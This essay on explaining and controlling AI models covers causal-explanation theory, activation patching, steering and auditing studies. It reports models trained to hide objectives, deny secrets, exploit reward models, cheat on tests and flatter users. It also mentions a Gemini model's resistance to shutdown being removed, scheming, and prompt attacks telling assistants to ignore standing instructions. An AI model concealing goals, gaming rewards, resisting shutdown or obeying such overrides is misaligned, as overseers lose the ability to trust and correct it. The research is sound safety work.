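Craver objects that a functional decomposition without real components either redescribes the behaviour or guesses at how some system might produce it. People can multiply by sliding two sticks marked with logarithmic scales past each other, but a description of the sticks doesn't explain how most people multiply. In 2011, he and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that a functional decomposition is a sketch of a mechanism. It has explanatory value because it partly describes how real components work, and it improves as researchers fill in which components do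 what. If nothing ties the simpler capacities in a decomposition to components, they could be an arbitrary way of dividing up what the system does.

The two indistinguishable versions of the alert program show where this objection is strongest. "It counts complaints up to ten" is true of one and false of the other. No outside test can meet Cummins's demand for independent evidence in this case, because their outputs never differ. Somebody has to open the program. (For the purpose of controlling its alerts, of course, the difference doesn't matter.)

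Weiskopf replies that models in psychology can explain without being sketches of anything. Two of his examples, ALCOVE and SUSTAIN, are models of how people sort things into categories. In ALCOVE, a person compares a new animal with each remembered example of a cat, a dog and so on, while in SUSTAIN she can compare it with averages of groups of examples. Both include "gates" that give more weight to whichever features the person is attending to. A gate need not correspond to any particular place in the brain, and the remembered examples may be spread over much of the cortex. Adding detail to these models would produce a finer description of functions instead of a map of the brain. Psychologists have nevertheless tested them against each other, mostly with behavioural data.

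He also denies that such models are merely phenomenal, because researchers can use them to predict the effects of changes. They can run ALCOVE with different settings, or damage it and see how its performance suffers. These tests alone show only how the program behaves. Experiments on people provide better support, since psychologists can change what someone attends to by rewarding correct answers or adding distractions.

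A third example works less well for Weiskopf. JIM, a model of how people recognise objects, needs distant units to fire at the same moment, so its designers joined them with links that carry signals infinitely fast. Weiskopf calls these links a useful fiction. He says that something in the brain does the same job, though how is poorly understood. Craver's complaint seems right here, since the links stand in for a missing explanation. The rest of the model may still explain a good deal.

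Outside experiments can therefore support a functional decomposition that does more than restate the behaviour, provided the simpler capacities also show up in other tasks. They give much weaker support to the claim that each capacity belongs to a separate component, since two components with similar training might overlook the same handwritten receipts.

### The same argument about neural networks

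White and d'Avila Garcez apply Woodward's standard to machine learning. They argue that telling Mr Jones only what salary would have got him his loan is a shallow causal explanation at best, because it leaves out which causes mattered most, what form their effects took and how they interacted. They ask instead for an equation that shows all three. Anyone who can query the system enough times can fit one without looking inside it. They add that a data scientist may need the most accurate equation available, while a bank customer may only want to know which features counted most.

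Such an equation explains, by Siegel and Craver's division, why the bank turned Mr Jones down, but not why the system treats incomes as it does. White and d'Avila Garcez ask whether physicists would accept a list of alternative outcomes in place of the governing equation. That comparison supports their demand for an equation, but the gas law is also an equation from physics, and it doesn't explain why gases behave as they do.

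Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, set a standard closer to Craver's. They warn against a "Re-description Fallacy", the mistake of trying to settle what a language model can do by saying it merely predicts the next token or multiplies matrices. Such statements are true, but they don't identify the causes of any particular ability. Even a complete mathematical description of the network would not explain what it does in a specific context.

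Millière and Buckner are equally wary of behavioural evidence. In 2023, Kosinski gave GPT-3 tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe, and it did about as well as nine-year-old children. Children may pass such tests by reasoning about other minds, while a language model might pass them by relying on patterns in text it has read. Millière and Buckner conclude that serious research on what these models can do has to study how they process information as well as how they behave.

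That seems right for their question, which is a constitutive one. But one of the best pieces of evidence they cite came from editing only the model's input. Ullman made small changes to the same tests, which still required the model to work out a false belief, and GPT-3 did much worse. This counts against the idea that it had a general ability to reason about beliefs. GPT-3 is now an old model, and its scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method works on any model. Controlled edits can rule out some accounts of what happens inside a model, though they can't single out the correct one.

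Millière and Buckner also claim that mechanistic explanations reveal opportunities for control that descriptions and laws do not. This criticism is fair for descriptions that rest only on correlations, but not for functional descriptions based on interventions. DeepMind's researchers had no account of Gemini's internal workings, yet they got it to accept shutdown every time by rewriting its instructions.

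### What remains in dispute

Once etiological and constitutive questions are separated, Siegel and Craver disagree little with Woodward. They say that one of his memory networks gives a constitutive explanation if it captures how the real mechanism is organised, even if it names no neural parts, but not if it reproduces only the inputs and outputs. Neuroscientists have to determine which is true of a given network. Weiskopf disagrees with the mechanists more deeply, because he thinks that a model can explain a capacity even when its elements cut across the parts of the brain.

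There is also no agreed account of which parts of a system are relevant to what the whole does. Woodward's theory describes when changing one thing changes another, but it assumes the two are separate, and a whole is not separate from its parts. Experiments on the inside of a system can also mislead as easily as experiments on its inputs. Siegel and Craver warn that surgeons might remove a brain region and find that the patient can no longer complete a memory, when the cause is swelling in a neighbouring region.

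It also isn't settled how far down an explanation should go. Woodward describes a contraption in which turning the handle of a toy cash register eventually turns the page of a book. The drawer pushes a golf ball, the ball pulls a string, and so on through thirteen steps. Listing the steps removes the mystery, but each step is itself a relationship between an input and an output that could be explained in turn. Some explanations are shallower than others. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a car that accelerated because Mary pressed the pedal, which they regard as superficial but still an explanation. Someone studying the refund assistant might stop at a component that detects receipts, or go on to ask how that component works. The lowest level isn't necessarily the best place to stop, since it contains only the arithmetic, which Millière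 and Buckner say explains nothing by itself.

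## What does access to the inside add?

Someone with a model's weights can intervene on its parts as well as its input. Suppose two refund assistants are indistinguishable from outside because both give a refund with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × max(R, L).

The two assistants differ internally. In the one-variable assistant, a receipt and a legal threat both switch on a single variable, roughly "this customer has grounds for a refund", which raises the chance of a refund. In the two-route assistant, the receipt and the threat act through separate components, and their effects combine only when the model selects its words.

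The difference matters if the shop wants legal threats to stop producing refunds. In the two-route assistant, a developer can disable the component that handles threats, and receipts will still produce refunds. In the one-variable assistant, disabling the variable would also stop receipts from producing refunds, so the developer has to break the link between threats and the variable. If the shop wants to suspend all refunds during an audit, the one-variable assistant is easier to change.

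### Which parts belong to the mechanism?

In 2007, Carl Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part is relevant to what a system does. The part is relevant if intervening on it can change the system's behaviour and manipulating that behaviour can change the part's activity. If neither is possible, the part is irrelevant. A neuroscientist might suppress a brain region to see whether memory suffers, then give people a memory task to see whether the region becomes active. Blood flow in the brain also rises during such tasks, but Craver excluded it from the mechanism because people could still do the task if someone prevented the rise.

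Baumgartner and Casini (2025) explain in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* what is wrong with the second half of the test. A whole can't change unless some of its parts change. Anything that changes the whole therefore also changes parts directly, which breaks Woodward's rule that an intervention must not act by a route that bypasses its target. *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018) raises the same problem. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies that scientists carry out such manipulations all the time, so the objection must be mistaken. But a scientist who gives someone a memory task is changing an input, which doesn't require intervening on a whole.

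The revised test of 2021 takes this view of the experiment. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, treat the behaviour as a relation between an input and an output, and count a part as relevant if it lies causally between them. Four findings together are enough to show this:

1. When the input is present but the experimenter blocks the part, the output changes or fails to appear.
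2. When she stimulates the part, the output appears.
3. When the input is present and the output follows, the part is active.
4. The activity she blocks or stimulates is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as the activity she observes in the third experiment.

A part can fail the test and still be relevant. Either of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one has no effect on it. Baumgartner and Casini object that the new test therefore can't exclude anything, although Craver's original aim was to separate the parts of a mechanism from everything else. They also object that it makes constitution just another kind of causation, and *Rethinking interlevel experiments* makes the same objection. That matters little to someone looking for intervention points, which are causes anyway. The lack of a test for irrelevance matters more, because she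 can't dismiss a component just because blocking it did nothing.

Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which a part passes the test although the input never acts through it. Suppose a component of a refund assistant responds to receipts only in French requests and affects refunds only in English ones. An experimenter who records it in French, then blocks and stimulates it in English, will wrongly conclude that receipts affect refunds through it. She can avoid this by using one language throughout, blocking the other routes from receipt to refund, and checking whether adding a receipt still changes the refund.

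### Copying one activation across

In a neural network, the things that lie between input and output are the activations. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, use "mediator" for any internal unit that passes on the effect of an input. It may be a neuron (a single number), an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), a whole layer, or a weighted combination of neurons. They measure its importance by its indirect effect,

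indirect effect = m(x) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where x is the prompt, m is some measure of the output, and z₂ is the value that the experimenter gives the mediator z. This resembles the effect of removing a feature from a request, except that she changes something inside the model and leaves the request alone.

In activation patching, she takes the new value from another prompt. To find out which component carries the effect of a receipt, she would:

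1. write two requests that differ only in the receipt, perhaps replacing it with a shopping list of the same length;
2. run the model on the request with the receipt and save its activations;
3. run the model on the other request, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let the computation continue;
4. measure how much the probability of "approved" rises;
5. repeat this for the other components.

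*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls this denoising, because the experimenter looks for components that restore the behaviour. In noising, the experimenter copies in the opposite direction, from the request without the receipt to the request with it, and looks for components whose replacement breaks the behaviour.

The two directions can give different results, just as adding and removing features did. Suppose the two-route assistant receives a full request, with both a receipt and a threat, and a bare request with neither. Copying either route's activation from the full request into the bare one raises the chance of a refund from 0.1 to 0.9. Copying either route's activation from the bare request into the full one (noising) leaves the chance at 0.9, because the other route still works. An experimenter who used only noising on this pair would miss both routes.

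To tell the assistants apart, she first uses requests with only a receipt to find a component whose replacement lowers the chance of a refund from 0.9 to 0.1. She then gives the same component its value from a bare request while the model processes other requests:

| Request | Chance of refund after the replacement, one-variable assistant | Chance of refund after the replacement, two-route assistant |
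|---|---|---|
| Receipt only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Threat only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Receipt and threat | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the threat also stops working, the component carries both effects. If the threat still works, she can't yet conclude that the routes are separate, because the one-variable assistant also needs a component that recognises receipts before the shared variable comes into play. Replacing that component would leave threats unaffected. She has to try replacing components closer to the output before she decides.

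Her choices can also affect the result. Setting a component to zero is simpler than copying a value, but *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that zeroing produces activations unlike the model's normal ones. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to receipts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results could change with the measure of output and with how researchers altered the prompt. It recommends replacing words with similar ones. Its experiments used models with at most 6 billion weights.

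### From components to an algorithm

Patching shows which components matter, but not what they compute. Causal abstraction addresses this by comparing the network with a much smaller causal model that a researcher proposes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model must determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. The proposed model has two yes-or-no variables, "above the lower limit" and "below the upper limit", and outputs yes if both are true.

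To test the small model, the researcher looks for a part of the network that plays the role of one of the model's variables. Suppose the limits are $2 and $8. She runs the network on an item that costs $5, but replaces the value of the "below the upper limit" part with its value from a run on a $9 item. If the small model is right, the answer should change to no. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the predicted answer.

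The relevant part is seldom a single neuron. A method called Distributed Alignment Search instead looks for a set of directions, each a weighted combination of neurons, and adjusts them until the swaps succeed as often as possible. If P is the projection onto those directions, the activations after a swap are

(I − P) × (activations for the $5 item) + P × (activations for the $9 item),

where I leaves a vector unchanged. Only the part along the chosen directions comes from the $9 item.

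Causal abstraction starts with a hypothesis, and researchers often don't have one. Attribution graphs, a method Anthropic published in March 2025, can suggest hypotheses. The method replaces part of the model with a trained imitation whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, the graph shows which features were active, with estimates of how much each contributed to the others and to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method on a model with 18 layers, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

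They found that when Claude wrote rhyming verse, it chose the last word of a line before writing the words leading up to it. This would be hard to discover from the finished poem. They also found that Claude processed the same prompt in three languages through similar circuits, which Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, takes as a hint of considerable generality. If a refund assistant recognised receipts in French and English through the same components, one internal change could cover many wordings that an outside experimenter would have to test separately.

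Each graph describes a single prompt, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. The graphs describe an imitation of the model, so a researcher still has to check them by intervening on the original. The tools work on popular open-weight models, so outsiders can run these checks too.

### What the inside takes from the outside

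Before patching a component, an experimenter needs a behaviour to explain and two prompts that produce different results. Input experiments supply both. If they show that polite wording doesn't affect refunds, she doesn't need to search for a component that carries its effect. Her choice of prompts also limits what she can find. If her request with a receipt is longer than the one without, she may find a component that responds to length rather than to the receipt.

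*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. A probe reads a property from a model's activations, and these probes were meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. Researchers average the activations separately over prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that resemble ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. A model's score is how well the resulting direction separates other test prompts from real ones. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher or lower.

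Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and wrapped identical tasks in all 36 combinations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from +0.94 to −0.82, even when only the ordinary-use wording changed. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative. A researcher who tested only one combination could have reached either of the published conclusions.

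Four models are very few for a correlation, but each combination gave a similar trend when Noël scored it on separate halves of the test items, and both positive and negative trends also appeared in two other model families. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. A much larger share came from the interaction between model and wording, as the models' ranking changed with the wording. More test items would therefore barely help, but more wordings would help considerably. Noël doesn't claim that models can't recognise tests, and all ten of the main models were small, with 7 billion weights or fewer. But researchers who use the same method to find directions for refusal and truthfulness should also vary their wordings.

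### How much an internal result supports

A probe is also weaker evidence than patching, because it shows only that activations are associated with something. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a narrow definition of "mechanistic" that requires causal evidence, like the one Barez and colleagues use, and so excludes most probes. But many researchers now use the word for any study of a model's internals.

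Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use Pearl's three levels of causal question to set out what each kind of evidence supports. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | One can tell from this layer whether the model will refuse | This layer produces the refusal |
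| Changing those activations changes the refusal rate | The change works under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work against new attacks |
| A certain change would have made the model refuse one harmful request that it granted | The change would have worked in that case | The change would work for other requests |

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. The pilot study relied on interpreting verbs such as "encodes", which different authors may use more or less strictly.

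They also argue that successful patching identifies a sufficient way to change the output, but not necessarily the only way. In the two-route assistant, copying the receipt component into a bare request produces a refund, but that doesn't make the component "the refund mechanism". To show that a component was necessary for a particular reply, an experimenter has to establish what would have happened without it. This is easier in a neural network than in most systems, because she can run the same request again with the component disabled. She still has to decide what to hold fixed, because another component may take over, as the second kidney does.

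In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues investigated how many explanations can pass the usual tests at once. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exactly one of A and B is true". Logic gates can compute this in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to examine every circuit, meaning every part that connects inputs to the output.

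They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. They also searched the network for two candidate algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, because they described different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

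As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more tasks reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. The problem may be smaller in language models, where nobody can count the circuits. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones.

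One response is to require that an explanation match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this explanatory faithfulness, and call matching the outputs behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is a better standard in principle, but the 159 fits had already passed a test of intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. Outside experiments have an advantage here, since Moore proved that the behaviour of a strongly connected machine has a single smallest description.

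The ambiguity is a limited problem for someone who wants to repair a model. If replacing a component stops threats from working and doesn't change the effect of receipts, the repair has worked on the tested requests, whether the component is better called "legal threat" or "angry customer". The name matters for requests she hasn't tested, because a component for anger would also affect how the model responds to furious customers who make no threats. She can find out which name fits better by sending some requests from such customers.

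### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Huang and colleagues tested whether internal causes help predict when a model will fail. They used five tasks, including the price question, and mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each task, they located the internal variables involved in correct answers. They then changed something that shouldn't matter, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign or adding spelling mistakes, and predicted which of the new answers would be right.

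Their best method takes the internal variable from the new prompt and copies it into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the outputs change as the small causal model predicts, the network has probably computed the variable properly, and the method predicts a correct answer. It did best on eight of the ten kinds of unfamiliar input. With the changed currency, it had an 86% chance of ranking a randomly chosen correct answer above a wrong one. The model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities of its first few tokens, gave 63%, and guessing would give 50%. On unfamiliar inputs, the method improved on earlier ones by about 14% on average.

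On familiar inputs, the advantage was small or absent. For MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the model's confidence did slightly better, probably because researchers have a very incomplete account of how models answer such varied questions. Huang and colleagues compared their method with confidence scores and with probes that ignored causal roles. They didn't compare it with a functional description built from input experiments, so their results don't show that internal causes would predict better than such a description. They also predicted only whether an answer was right, not what a wrong answer would be.

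*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, a contest now under way. Entrants receive an olympiad-level maths problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still succeed on altered versions. In the organisers' early trials with an 8-billion-weight model, a probe of its activations was right up to 58% of the time and a method based on its confidence up to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures are uncertain by several points, and entrants may do much better.

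The organisers find the right answers by changing the problems and running the models again. Anyone who can write such variants can do the same without looking inside the models, so predictions based on their internals will be most useful where variants are hard to write or failures are too rare to find by testing.

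## Which approach gives better control where both have been tried?

Suppose the shop wants its refund assistant to mention the returns policy in every reply. It can put this in the standing instructions or, if it has the model's weights, change the activations so that the assistant mentions the policy without being told to. Researchers have compared these two methods on the same models. They have also compared tools for discovering what a model does.

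### Getting a concept into a reply

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, gave ordinary requests to two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and tried to make them work an unrelated concept into their answers, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The simplest kind of steering adds the same list of numbers to the activations at one layer:

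new activations = old activations + α × w,

where w is a direction associated with the concept and α sets the strength.

There are several ways to find w. Difference in means, the method behind the test-recognition probes, is applied here to texts with and without the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that represents the activations as a combination of many units, only a few of which are active at once. The researcher steers with the unit whose description matches the concept. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns from examples to recognise the concept and produce it.

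For prompting, GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it in front of the request. They also tried fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the replies they wanted. A language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), answering the request (r) and being fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f),

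or 0 if any of the three is 0. A fluent and relevant reply that includes the concept clumsily gets 1.5, and one that leaves it out gets nothing. The averages over the two layers were:

| Method | Type | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Steering | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Steering | 0.24 | 0.24 |
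| Sparse autoencoder | Steering | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting worked much better than the steering methods on the larger model, even though the researchers tuned only the steering methods. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths on some requests and used the best one on others. Strong steering also made replies less relevant to the request.

The ranking depends a little on what counts as steering. LoReFT edits activations using a rule learned from examples, but Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning. If LoReFT is counted as steering, steering matches prompting on the small model and trails it by 0.3 on the larger one.

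Internal methods did better at recognising concepts than at producing them. A probe had a 94% chance of ranking a text that contained the concept above one that didn't, compared with 93% for a language model that read the text. But steering along the probe's direction scored only 0.10, which shows that activations can predict a feature of the output without giving much control over it.

Every concept in AxBench began as a short description, so a prompt could always state the target. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, remark that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. For a shop choosing between the two methods, that training is a reason to write a prompt. But the results provide little evidence about targets that people can recognise but can't easily describe, such as one employee's manner.

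Cost doesn't explain the result. Wu and colleagues spent less than a cent per concept to generate 144 examples. Prompting adds computation to every request, since the model has to process the prompt each time. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on Gemma-2-9B with prompts that averaged 93 tokens, and got almost the same score (1.08). The bigger practical difference is that steering requires access to the activations.

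### Better ways to steer

Sparse autoencoders scored poorly partly because of the units chosen. Some units become active when a concept appears in the input but have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) kept only units that strongly affect the output and nearly tripled the score. Tripling AxBench's figure for Gemma-2-9B would give about 0.5, half of what prompting achieved.

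Jørgensen and Hansen instead looked for units that were active on posts with a particular tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites this did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

Both studies selected units that worked, which also determined the concepts they tested, so their results show how well the best units steer. Someone who needs a particular concept may find no unit for it, but can always write a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the strength separately for each unit, which took 400 replies (20 at each of 20 strengths). They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

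In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made more progress by changing how they trained the edits. Their method, RePS, uses pairs of replies to the same request, one with the concept and one without. It trains the edit to favour the reply with the concept when applied forwards and the reply without it when applied in reverse. On Gemma-2-2B, the best internal method now scored 0.80, compared with 0.71 for prompting. Prompting still did better on three larger models, the largest with 27 billion weights.

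### When a user tries to undo the instruction

A customer might tell the refund assistant to ignore its standing instructions. Wu and colleagues tested this kind of override with 20 types of content that a program can check for. They either told each model to avoid the content or steered it away, while the user's message asked it to disregard any such rule. The table compares these results with those from the ordinary test of adding a concept. For the two smaller models, the last column shows the result from the better of two layers.

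| Model | Adding a concept: prompt | Adding a concept: best internal method | Avoiding content under attack: prompt | Avoiding content under attack: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.49 | 1.23 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.55 | 1.27 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

As the models grew, prompting got better at adding concepts but worse at resisting attacks. Both trends make sense if larger models are better at following instructions, including an attacker's, though an attacker can't change α by writing a message.

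Steering has drawbacks even here. Without an attack, prompting was also better at keeping a concept out of replies (1.26 against 1.03 on the largest model), so choosing steering lowers quality somewhat in ordinary conversations. The choice of layer matters a lot too. On Gemma-2-9B, steering at the other layer scored 0.52 under attack, slightly worse than the prompt. The attacks told the model to disobey its prompt, but someone who knew about the steering might find messages that counteract it.

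In a different attack, the user's message contained many examples of the model breaking the rule. Steering did about as well as a prompt placed after the user's message, and much better than one placed before it. However, when the prompt comes after the message, the model sometimes reveals it to the user.

### Making a model write Chinese

*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer win for an internal method, which looks for a small set of neurons sufficient to produce a given output. The method ranks neurons with an attribution graph and adds them one at a time, fixing each at a high value, until the model gives the same output for at least 90% of altered versions of the prompt. It then removes any unnecessary neurons. It needed an average of 1.5 neurons on one set of test sentences and 2.8 on another.

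To test this as a means of control, Yu and colleagues used four Chinese prompts to find a set of neurons sufficient to keep Gemma-2-2B writing in Chinese. When they fixed those neurons while the model completed English sentences, it switched to Chinese 89.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for in-context learning (putting instructions or examples in the prompt). Fixing the five neurons with the highest scores in the attribution graph worked only 14.8% of the time, so searching for a sufficient set made a large difference.

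The comparison with prompting is less convincing. "Write in Chinese" is easy to put into words, but Yu and colleagues don't give their wording, and another prompt might have done much better. They also tested only one small model, and in the other studies prompting did worst on small models. The Chinese text was somewhat closer in meaning to the English (0.29 against 0.24, where 1 is identical), but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Similarity is also a rough measure here, since the model was supposed to continue the sentence, not translate it.

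WASD also takes more computing time. Computing one attribution graph took 38 seconds, and the search took another 44 seconds on eight graphics processors. That time is worth spending on a change the shop will use thousands of times, if it really works better than a well-written prompt.

### Finding a behaviour that nobody has described

People have to notice an unwanted behaviour before they can change it. Researchers test tools for detecting such behaviour by training a model to act oddly and hide it, then asking an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is to find it.

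In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models' replies, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of human investigators tried to discover it, and three succeeded. The team that failed could only query the model, but it also lacked the training data, which the other teams could search. The result therefore shows that fuller access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model.

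In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) separated the tools more cleanly. They trained some models to give hints about a secret word without saying it, others to obey a coded instruction in the prompt, and others to assume that the user was a man or a woman. All the models denied having a secret. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret with help from one tool at a time.

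The best tools used only text. In prefilling, the investigator starts the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:". In user sampling, the investigator has the model write the user's next message, which it may do without the secrecy it learned as an assistant. These tools succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Tools that read activations also helped, but less. None of the tools did well at finding the secret word on direct questions, although prefilling improved when the investigator asked for the word in another language.

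Cywiński and colleagues explain that reading activations was less effective on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without first working out the secret, in which case its activations may not contain it. On ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret, the internal tools improved the guesses significantly.

The ranking also depended on how the researchers built the models. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This left strong traces in the activations and made internal tools unrealistically effective at finding the word. They then added ten times as many unrelated conversations, which weakened the traces. If the secrets of real models arise more gradually, they may be harder still to find with internal tools.

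### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) widened the test to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. They taught the models 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the models from confessing.

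The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every model and tool. The main results were:

| Addition to ordinary chat | Investigations that succeeded |
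|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, operated by the investigator | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion means running the model on plain text without the chat template. The helper is another language model that writes many varied inputs and returns all the results. The helper accounted for most of the difference. Without the helper, the investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available.

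Internal tools helped with only one type of model. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations and given the same weaker training. For models given the stronger training, they lowered success by between three and four percentage points. Steering towards honesty made results worse because the models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false confessions.

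As expected, text completion did best on models that had learned from documents, because it lets the model continue the kind of text it learned the behaviour from. It succeeded on these models more than 80% of the time. On models that combined demonstrations with the stronger training, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

The comparison also favoured the text tools because the helper could write new inputs to follow up a hint from the investigator, while three of the internal tools read activations from 50 general-purpose prompts. An internal tool that followed up hints in the same way might do better. A more capable investigator might also make better use of complicated internal results. On a model that cheated on programming tests, for instance, the sparse autoencoder found units related to programming problems, but the investigator didn't check for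 cheating.

In one case, a text tool revealed an intervention point. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the helper had the models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then varied the user's employer and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

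In a case that went better for the internal tools, models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the model that was trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, ordinary chat found this behaviour once in 16 attempts and a sparse autoencoder found it 8 times. A tool that describes activations in plain language found it 14 times, and two of the text tools each found it 15 times.

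*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before trying a new method, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. The failures point to a problem with the test models, since an investigator can hardly be blamed for missing a behaviour that a model seldom shows. Sheshadri and colleagues did check that their main set of Llama models showed the behaviours more strongly than the original Llama, but this is a less demanding test.

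Other results favour internal access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, in which a language model compared activations before and after fine-tuning and inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than was possible with prompting. But fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces, and an outsider seldom has a copy of the model from before the training.

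### What should count as success?

All these comparisons score a method by what someone achieves with it. The philosopher Maya Krishnan defended that standard in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that people want interpretable systems to serve other goals, such as detecting discrimination, and can often pursue those goals directly. Stephen Casper made a similar case in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), where he urged researchers to show that their tools help engineers with practical problems, in competition with other methods.

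Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind adopted much of this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They choose a problem that matters for safety, try simple methods such as prompting first, and move to more complicated ones if those fail. They measure progress on tasks where they can see whether a method worked. The shutdown experiment on Gemini fits this approach, since reading the model's reasoning and rewriting the prompt were enough.

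In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of understanding networks completely. One of his reasons is that the same behaviour may fit explanations that differ in important ways, such as that the model is honest or that it is scheming. This is a good argument if an honest model and a scheming one would behave differently in some untested situation, but it has less force if they would behave the same in every situation.

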